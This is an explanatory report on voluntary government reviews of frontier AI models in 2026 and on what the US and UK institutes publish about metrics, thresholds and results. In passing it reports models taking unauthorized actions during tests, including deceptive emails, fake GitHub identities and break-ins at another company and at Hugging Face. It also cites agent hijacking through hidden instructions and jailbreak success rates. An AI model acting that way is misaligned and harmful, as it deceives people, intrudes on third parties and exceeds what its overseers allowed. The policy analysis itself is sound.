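# Disclosure of evaluation metrics and external audit in voluntary AI model reviews

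## How voluntary model reviews work and what they could disclose

A voluntary model review is a government examination of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that the developer has no legal duty to accept. Government scientists or security officials get access to the model, usually before the public does, and test whether it could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, has handled much of this work. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The developer and the government settle the terms between themselves, and customers, rival firms and legislators learn only what either party publishes or someone leaks.

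### One review from access to release

The US review of GPT-5.6, a family of OpenAI models, ran from about late May to early July 2026. It began with the government getting access to the model. OpenAI had been previewing the model to the government for about a month when it announced a limited launch on June 26, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House early in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It is uncertain how much access the government had. OpenAI wrote that it had previewed its plans "and the models' capabilities", which could describe either a briefing or weeks of hands-on testing.

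Evaluators next choose their tests and try to draw out everything the model can do. For example, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from CAISI's parent institute, NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, evaluators from across government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Safeguards are removed because a safeguarded model refuses many dangerous requests, which hides what it could do for someone who had found a way around the safeguards.

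The next step is to score the model and compare the score with a threshold at which the government treats a model differently. For GPT-5.6, a comparison with one other model seems to have taken the place of that threshold. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, reported that OpenAI and the administration saw GPT-5.6 as "on par" with Mythos, a model from the rival developer Anthropic whose hacking skills had raised fears in Washington and on Wall Street. President Donald Trump had ordered agencies on June 2 to set a classified threshold for cyber capability, but he gave them 60 days, and the review framework did not yet exist.

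The review ends with a report to the decision-maker and a decision. The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release because of the model's capabilities. Altman told his staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", and OpenAI launched with around 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration approved a broad rollout in early July, which allowed a public launch. Gold's account of the June decision relies on an unnamed source and a memo that another outlet had quoted, and it includes no test, score or cut-off.

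Reviews under the framework that the administration completed in August may follow a firmer routine. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes this routine, drawing on press reports and people familiar with the process. A developer may hand over a model, as close to launch-ready as possible, for up to 30 days before release. The model sits in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and a mix of administration officials, rather than one agency, runs the review. This account is second-hand because the White House kept the framework's text private.

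### Metrics, thresholds and elicitation

Suppose evaluators give a model 50 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each, and it completes 10. The metric is the quantity the test measures, in this case the share of tasks completed, and the model scores 20 percent. Suppose also that the government wants a restricted release for any model that completes at least half the tasks. The threshold is the value at which a model's classification or a decision about it changes. Here it is 50 percent, well above the model's score.

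Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability, through tools, better prompts, repeated attempts or the removal of safeguards. It can change a score substantially. If a model has a one-in-five chance of completing any given task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of completing the task at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.2)^*k*. With five attempts, that is about 67 percent, which puts the same model clearly above the threshold on the same tasks. In practice, repetition usually raises the score less than the formula suggests, because some tasks stay out of reach however often a model tries. Still, a reader who sees "20 percent" without the number of attempts cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out.

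UK AISI went beyond repeating tests when it evaluated Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Nolan reported that the institute deliberately gave the models internet access and turned off key cyber-safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous uses. Those choices bring test conditions closer to those of a capable attacker. They also allowed the models to take unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including deceptive emails and fake identities on the software platform GitHub.

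An evaluator is anyone who tests a model, whether a CAISI scientist who runs the 50 hacking tasks or an OpenAI employee who runs them before the government does. In an external audit, by contrast, a body outside the developer assesses the developer's claims or controls against stated criteria. Suppose a company claims that its monitoring catches at least 95 of every 100 attempts to use its model for hacking. If an outside firm plants 200 such attempts, counts how many the monitoring catches and reports whether the claim held, it has carried out a very narrow audit.

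### Government review, third-party evaluation and audit

These activities share some techniques, and people often use their names loosely, but they differ in who asks the question and what counts as an answer.

Governments review a model to learn what it can do and whether they should act on that. Their evaluators can draw on classified knowledge of how attackers work that outsiders lack, and the same government may control exports, buy AI services or press a company to delay a launch. A third-party evaluation usually addresses a similar question about capability or behavior, but a private company or nonprofit does the testing, commonly at the developer's invitation. Nolan recounts that while Irregular, a security company, was evaluating Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, an error in Irregular's setup let the model reach the internet, where it broke into another company's systems. Someone might therefore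 want to check an outside evaluator's own controls as well.

An audit tests a claim against a standard set in advance, and the auditor must conclude whether the claim holds. A third-party evaluator can run the same experiments without reaching such a conclusion, for example by reporting only that a model solved a surprising number of tasks.

The distinction matters for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the safety commitment that six AI companies signed in September 2026. Each signatory is to work with an independent external "auditor or evaluator". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* repeats that phrase in its summary of the terms. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the signatories share no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of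 AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed in December to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. Unless an auditor brings its own criteria, it could have no settled standards to audit against for its first month.

### Six things a review can disclose

A government could disclose some parts of a review and not others. For example, it could publish its rules but keep every score secret, or release scores without explaining how it got them. It helps to distinguish six kinds of information, because different people need different kinds.

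1. The terms of the scheme. These cover which models qualify, how long the government keeps access, who may use the model in that time and what protects the developer's trade secrets. Developers need them in order to decide whether to join. When the White House briefed selected companies on the August framework, Semafor observed that firms outside the briefing could face a complicated choice about opting in. Nolan found that companies working with open weights, meaning models whose internal parameters anyone can download, did not know whether they could submit a model at all. Legislators and allied governments could use the terms to judge what the scheme leaves out.

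2. The criteria and thresholds. A developer who knows them can predict, months ahead, whether a model in training will fall under review, and can plan the launch around it. Researchers can argue that the bar sits too high or measures the wrong skill. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that classified criteria may leave developers unable to tell in advance whether they meet the threshold, and that such criteria escape the public comment that usually accompanies federal standard-setting. Plain words need definitions as well. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", both reportedly part of the test for coverage.

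3. The test methods: the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards and the rules for scoring. Other evaluators need these to repeat a test or to judge whether the elicitation was serious. Even a plain count depends on them. UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorized actions in its July tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5, yet the institute said that they stemmed from a few connected behaviors and were not 19 separate incidents. A reader with only the totals might conclude that one model was more than eight times as dangerous as the other.

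4. The results. Hospitals, banks and others who run vulnerable systems could use them to decide how fast to patch before a capable model comes out, and business customers could use them to compare products. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, draws a comparison with cars: federal researchers crash them with dummies inside, share the data with the public and prescribe safety standards. The analogy has a limit, since crash data gives little help to anyone who wants to cause a crash, while a detailed account of a successful hack might help a hacker. The number of reviews is in any case large enough for the question to matter. By May 2026, NIST reported, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that nobody had yet released.

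5. The decisions that followed, with the reasons and the name of the office that took them. The company concerned needs the reasons if it wants to fix the problem or contest the outcome, and legislators need them to see whether the government treats like cases alike. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed an export-control order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, whereas OpenAI received a request from the White House about a model that its own maker and the administration considered comparable. The cases may have differed in ways that justified the difference. Without stated reasons an outsider has no means of telling, which is part of what Brad Carson, who heads a political group in favor of AI safety, meant when he described the government's approach to Gold as "ad hoc, personalized, opaque".

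6. The evaluators' identity and interests: who ran the tests, who paid them and whom they answer to. Anyone deciding how far to trust a finding can use this. CAISI's own year shows how tangled it can get. Collin Burns, a former researcher at both Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the director's post after four days. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his equity in the company to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By November the worry ran in another direction. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the center more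 money and standing.

An entry on this list can be partly public. A government might name the kind of skill it measures but withhold the cut-off, or share the cut-off only with developers. Even if information is published, someone outside must still be able to check whether it is true.

### The schemes so far

The arrangements now in force in the United States grew up in layers, with some of the same companies in each.

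- July 2023: President Joe Biden announced voluntary pledges under which leading AI companies would set up systems to monitor themselves, an arrangement that Sanger (2026) compares closely with the Accord of 2026.
- 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic began evaluation partnerships with the US AI Safety Institute, the body that the Trump administration renamed CAISI in 2025, and renegotiated them by May 2026.
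- May 5, 2026: CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before public release.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, whose text is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and so set in motion a classified test of cyber capability and a voluntary framework for early government access.
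- August 3, 2026: the White House announced that the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents, as reported in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).
- September 29, 2026: Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the Accord, which calls for internal controls, outside scrutiny and board oversight.

The August framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This was apparently deliberate, since three people familiar with the discussions had told Axios that only participating companies would receive the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

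On taking office in 2025, Trump told officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) attributes the administration's later shift towards caution to models that had evaded their guardrails, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses, and Mythos's ability to find flaws in software. The newer framework did not replace the older agreements. CAISI assesses biological and chemical risks as well as hacking, while the June order concerns cyber capability. When the May agreements became public, Tom's Hardware could not establish how they would fit with the White House review then under discussion.

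### What "voluntary" means

The reviews are legally voluntary, so a developer that declines a CAISI evaluation or stays out of the August framework breaks no rule. Trump's order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or clearance before release, and the Accord creates no new regulatory requirement, although Trump called it "morally binding".

Companies nevertheless have reasons to feel that they should accept, the most concrete being the government's other powers. On June 12, 2026, it barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply, and the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to the White House's request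 about GPT-5.6. It called the limited launch "the strongest path to broader availability" but objected to such a process as a long-term default. Gold reports no threat, and the order of events does not prove one. Still, OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best products in an afternoon, so it had grounds to treat the request with care.

Reputation and custom put pressure on companies more slowly. Ropes & Gray expects that a voluntary scheme with wide participation will tend to become a standard of care, so that a company outside it faces informal pressure and awkward questions. Smaller laboratories told Nolan they fear that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" models, which would hurt firms that the framework leaves out, even if they never refused anything. Participants also help choose the "trusted partners" who get a new model early, and being chosen has commercial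 value.

Critics disagree about how the arrangement fails. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who says the order does almost nothing to protect Americans because it is voluntary, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who writes of the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". An analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary form but told PBS that the National Security Agency's director has wide discretion to decide which models qualify, which could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is clashing with. These objections are compatible, because a scheme without legal force can be too weak to stop a determined company and still let officials pressure a vulnerable one.

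Companies have also pressed the government. Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft in May after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, Lennett reports, and the period of government access fell from 90 days in that draft to 30 in the final order. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google later commented on a draft of the August framework, according to Axios. Companies with that access could bargain over the terms they were volunteering for, while a smaller developer had to decide whether to volunteer without having seen them.

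## What government reviewers have published

CAISI has tested far more models than it has reported on. Between November 2024 and September 2026, it published at least eight reports on particular models, two on American models and six on Chinese models. Both reports on American models date from late 2024, when the center was still called the US AI Safety Institute. UK AISI tests many of the same models and has published more than CAISI about the American ones.

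### The joint reports of 2024

The American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. The reports came out after release, in November and December 2024, and NIST still lists both among CAISI's updates. Both reports cover biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The Sonnet report also covers safeguards, which the testers probed by trying to make the model answer requests it should refuse.

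Each institute ran its own tests, comparing Sonnet with its predecessor and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Sonnet. These comparisons help a reader judge how much a new model adds to what people could already use. They don't show how much would be too much, and neither report gives a score at which either government would have objected to a release. The institutes also cautioned that their findings were preliminary, that they had worked with limited time and resources, and that nobody should take the results as a judgment that a model was safe to release.

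### DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI's next report of this kind, published on September 30, 2025, was about the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The choice followed from President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The same summary mentions that CAISI is tasked with assessing the capabilities of American systems, but it mentions no duty to publish those assessments.

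CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

The widest gaps in capability were in hacking and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models. One American model cost 35 percent less on average to do similar work. CAISI also tested hijacking attacks, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's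 safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took the report as proof that "American AI dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind". The scores, which CAISI set out again in December 2025, show that the American lead depended heavily on the subject, which his summary did not convey. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent and V3.1 scored 40. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the best American model scored 90.2 and V3.1 scored 89. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on both sets of competition mathematics.

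Those scores appeared alongside CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party talking points CAISI tested when the questions were in Chinese, and with 7 percent when they were in English.

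On May 1, 2026, CAISI (2026) published another report on a DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, which it placed about eight months behind the American frontier. The estimate comes from a statistical method that educational testers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each AI model *i* has a capability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the model's chance of completing the task is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty therefore has an even chance of completing it.

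CAISI reports capability on a scale where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. It fits the scores to its test results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of success are more than 12 times as high, so on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. The estimate of V4 Pro's lag is based on its score being close to that of GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

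DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains at least part of the difference between these results and CAISI's. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79. On PortBench, a non-public benchmark on which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 and Opus 4.6 scored 60. Public problems may have appeared in a model's training data, which would inflate its score. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks in advance. However, outsiders cannot run PortBench, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's 32 percent on the main hacking benchmark from only a subset of the tasks.

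The finding on cost had changed since 2025. V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. The choice of comparison also matters here, since only GPT-5.4 mini met CAISI's conditions for price and performance. Still, CAISI would probably have left this result out if it published only what suited the Commerce Secretary.

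### How much of the testing is public

By May 5, 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and published five reports on particular models: the two from 2024, two on DeepSeek and one on Kimi K2 Thinking. The reports assess seven models in total. If each model counts as one evaluation, fewer than one in five evaluations has a public report.

This share is only a rough guide, because CAISI did not define what it counted as an evaluation. One chart in the V4 Pro report uses results from 35 models, most of which have no report of their own. NIST's list of CAISI updates leaves out the Kimi K2 Thinking report, so it may leave out others. CAISI published three more reports after May.

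| Published | Model | Developer | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic, US | US and UK institutes |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI, US | US and UK institutes |
| September 30, 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek, China | CAISI |
| December 12, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China | CAISI |
| May 1, 2026 | V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | CAISI |
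| July 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | CAISI |
| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | CAISI and UK AISI |
| September 17, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | CAISI |

None of the eight reports concerns an American model that was still unreleased when the report appeared. CAISI has tested such models, since its May announcement mentioned state-of-the-art systems that "remain unreleased". Its findings have stayed with the government and the developers, except where a company chose to describe the testing.

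The nearest thing to an exception is a column of comparison figures in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). One of the comparison models was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to trusted cyber defenders, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. On another set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 70.5 to 65.6. CAISI was evidently able to publish hacking scores for a restricted American model, at least in a report about a Chinese one.

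Many of the other entries on NIST's list cover testing methods or CAISI's partnerships. They include a paper on the statistics of evaluation results, a review of current monitoring practices, a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined, and an arrangement to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI. The guidance can help other evaluators improve their work, but it doesn't help a hospital or bank judge a particular model.

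### The deleted announcement and the June instruction

The figure of more than 40 evaluations comes from the announcement of CAISI's May 5 agreements, a page the Commerce Department has taken down. Reuters found that the link led to an error message by the afternoon of May 11 and later redirected to CAISI's website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to a request for comment.

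The text of the removed page survives on a press-release service. It gave the number of evaluations and outlined how the testing worked, including the role of the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies who give regular feedback on evaluations. Removing the page did not necessarily end the agreements. In November the center's home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still listed voluntary agreements with developers among its tasks. The list also includes leading "unclassified evaluations" of national-security risks, but it contains no commitment to publish them.

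In June, the Wall Street Journal reported an unofficial explanation for the removal. Its story, which Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said White House officials had instructed CAISI to remove the announcement. They also said administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed the week before. CAISI could continue testing models and working with other agencies.

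CAISI's later output does not fit a complete ban. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17 and a joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3 six days later. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 came out in September. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, NIST described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months. In copies of NIST's list, the newest entry on June 4 was the V4 Pro report. By November 24 the list had gained the three assessments and a guide to handling incidents during AI training and evaluation.

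Nobody has published the instruction, so its scope can only be inferred. It cannot have paused all reports until the administration finished its framework, because two reports came out in July and the framework was not complete until August 3. Most likely, the instruction covered only American models or made an exception for Chinese ones, which the AI Action Plan directs CAISI to report on. Officials may also have approved each report separately or lifted the instruction within weeks. The dates alone are not enough to determine which happened.

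The instruction's effect on reports about American models is even harder to see. CAISI was not regularly publishing findings on these models before June 2026. When the Journal's story appeared, CAISI had not published a report devoted to one for about 18 months. The instruction may have stopped reports that staff were preparing, but the Journal does not identify any.

An Associated Press story of November 2026 reports that the center "has stopped publishing its research" and that Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of certain AI systems had suddenly stopped. The first statement is too broad, given the July and September assessments. Congress's concern makes more sense if it was about American systems, but the story does not specify which reports the lawmakers meant.

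### CAISI and the White House

The June instruction raised the question of who controls CAISI. The center has few formal protections. Tom's Hardware noted in May that CAISI still lacked permanent legal standing because Congress had passed none of the draft bills that would grant it. Its budget is $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The director who followed Collin Burns resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

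Some of the conflict was between officials competing for the same work. The Journal's sources said that Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security considerations a larger part in model evaluation. Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI sided with CAISI and asked for the center to get more resources and responsibilities. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was "working closely together" and praised Cairncross's work. Her statement, as the Journal quoted it, did not address the halt to publication.

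Control of the center may have begun to shift before the instruction. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary of reporting by The Information, dates the change to about April 2026. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to manage the center jointly around that time. If that is right, Cairncross was already one of CAISI's managers when he told it in June to stop publishing. The instruction would then look less like outside interference, but it would raise more doubt about how independent the center had been before it.

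In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. That is reasonable if the government wants to act quickly on test results, but it makes it harder for the center to publish findings that those decision-makers might find awkward.

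The following month, the Associated Press (AP) described informal reporting to a White House office, which may be part of the same arrangement. The AP's sources asked for anonymity to protect current employees. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions but issued a statement about continued American leadership, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers. The part of the statement that the AP reported neither confirmed nor denied the arrangement.

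Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the agency that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required executive discretion and secrecy. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents about the August framework despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

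None of these accounts describes the White House changing a test result. Selective publication is the better-documented concern. CAISI has said publicly how many evaluations it has done but has not listed them, so outsiders could not tell if officials withheld an unwelcome report.

### UK AISI's record

UK AISI has published a wider range of material. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, pools results from many models to show how capabilities have changed since the institute began testing. That makes it more useful for following the pace of change than for deciding about a particular product.

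In 2026 the institute published more about individual models, including an evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos. It also disclosed that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorized actions in its July tests, which was awkward for the developers and for the institute, which had chosen the test settings. CAISI has published no comparable report about an American model since 2024.

Also in July, UK AISI analyzed the gap in hacking ability between open-weight models and the frontier. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight model at its release. The institute used narrow tasks, which test single skills at four levels of difficulty, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out a long attack. It also cited results from internal testing in 2025, so some of its results reach the public long after the tests.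 By then they are more useful to researchers than to a hospital or bank that had to prepare for a new model.

UK AISI has also released Inspect, its software for running AI evaluations, as open source. CAISI used an agent built into Inspect to test V4 Pro and rewrote ExploitBench to run on Inspect for its GLM-5.2 assessment. Other testers can use Inspect without asking either government, but they cannot obtain the private tasks the two bodies run on it.

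UK AISI and CAISI published their most recent joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week after Moonshot AI released the model and four days before its deadline for making the weights available to download. Defenders therefore had a short public warning before anyone could run the model outside Moonshot's control.

One test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models managed it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

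The institutes noted that the simulated network had no active defenders, that models faced no penalty for setting off security alerts, and that the designers had deliberately included a route for the attack. The single success therefore suggests that Kimi K3 could attack a small, badly defended company once inside its network, but it is much weaker evidence about a well-guarded one. The way Moonshot AI hosted the model also restricted which tests the institutes could run, so they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

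The details of such tests matter, as GLM-5.2's scores on ExploitBench show. The joint report gives 24 percent, whereas CAISI's own report six days earlier gave 21.4 percent, with a margin of 0.9. Different settings or scoring methods could explain the gap. It is small compared with Kimi K3's score of 32 percent, but it would matter if a government had set a threshold at 23 percent.

The table below compares what each body has published with the six kinds of information a review could disclose. It excludes leaks and press reports.

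| Information | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of the scheme | An outline of its agreements, in an announcement that the Commerce Department removed | Little in its model reports, which concentrate on results |
| Criteria and thresholds | Comparisons with other models, but no score that triggers action | Levels of difficulty for hacking tasks, but no score that triggers action |
| Test methods | Detailed for Chinese models, except for private tasks | Open-source software and descriptions of tests, but some tasks stay private |
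| Results | Reports on Chinese models; since 2024, American models mainly as comparisons | Reports on named American and Chinese models, and pooled trends |
| Decisions and reasons | None in its model reports | None in its model reports; the institute does not approve releases |
| Evaluators' identity and interests | Names the center, but not its reported line to the White House | Names the institute and, in joint work, its partner |

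## The case for keeping criteria and results confidential

Some of what a government learns in a model review would help attackers or competitors if it became public. Defenders of the August framework's secrecy have cited national security and the fact that the document is still changing, as Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026). A fuller case would include the need to protect the trade secrets of companies that submit models and to keep those companies willing to submit them.

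### What publication could give away

To write a realistic hacking test, an agency has to use attacks it knows about. Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) writes 50 tasks, three of which depend on software flaws that it has found but the software's makers have not yet fixed. If it published the tasks, anyone could exploit those flaws. If it published only short descriptions, foreign intelligence services could still see which kinds of system the NSA can break into. Publishing a threshold would reveal less, but it would show a hostile government how much help from AI American officials consider dangerous.

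Results can be sensitive too. A report that a new model is unusually good at attacking the control systems of power stations points attackers to a model worth stealing and a target worth trying, perhaps months before operators can fix the weaknesses. Small disclosures can also reveal more in combination than they do separately. If the agency published scores for six models on the same secret tasks, a careful reader might work out what the tasks involved by comparing the scores with each model's known strengths.

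The White House has briefly argued that national-security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Some critics of the secrecy accept this argument. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the program works. Protect Democracy, the nonprofit suing to obtain the framework, states in its *Complaint* (2026) that it does not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds. However, the argument does not extend to every hacking score, since CAISI published scores for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview in July 2026, apparently without revealing any secret technique.

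When a developer submits a model weeks before launch, officials may learn secrets such as the launch date, the first customers, and where the model is better or worse than its competitors. A rival with that information could bring forward its own launch or go after the same customers. Investors could also profit from it, since two of the leading companies were reportedly preparing very large public offerings when Protect Democracy sued. A leak of the model's weights would be the worst, because a thief who copied them would have the product itself.

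Many of these secrets stop being secret at launch, when the release date is public and customers and rivals can try the model. Commercial confidentiality is therefore a good reason to delay publishing a result but a much weaker reason to withhold it permanently. A bad score might still hurt sales after launch, but customers would want to see it for the same reason. Model weights and the details of safeguards need protection for longer.

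### Whether companies would share less

Under a voluntary scheme, the government gets only what a company agrees to provide. Suppose taking part is worth $10 million to a company, through security advice and better relations with officials, and a published bad finding would cost it $100 million in sales. A company that sees a 5 percent chance of a bad finding expects publication to cost it $5 million, so it joins, but one that sees a 20 percent chance expects to lose $20 million and stays out. If the findings stay secret, both join. Publication would therefore tend to drive away the companies whose models most need a review. Others might take part but limit the review by leaving all the model's safeguards on or allowing less time for testing.

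This argument's strength depends on how much companies gain by joining, which may be a lot. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces". A legal commentary on Mondaq says participation may be close to mandatory in practice. A company in that position would tolerate a good deal of disclosure before it withdrew.

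Experience since 2024 gives the argument only weak support. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements with the American institute after it published reports on their models, although those reports came out only after launch. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page account and invited two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the incident, and they produced their own report. Protect Democracy points out that the public had both reports within about six weeks. But OpenAI chose to allow this scrutiny, and it might have been less open with a government agency that could publish without its consent.

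### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump assigned the work in section 3 to the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency). The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only consulted, through the director of NIST, and the section does not mention CAISI. Security agencies therefore have considerable influence over how much becomes public.

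Section 3(a) calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others before making "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, deciding which models meet it, or both.

Under the same clause, officials are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not define "appropriate" or say who decides. A developer could receive its model's score with or without the threshold. Axios interprets the phrase as limiting who may see the threshold. Officials may also give results to researchers outside the company that made the model, but they are not required to. It is also unclear whether the outcome alone, such as the fact that a model qualified,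 must stay secret along with the tests.

Section 3(b), which creates the voluntary framework, does not use the word "classified". Under 3(b)(i), developers can ask the government whether a model in development meets the definition. Under 3(b)(ii), they can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore end when the first chosen partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

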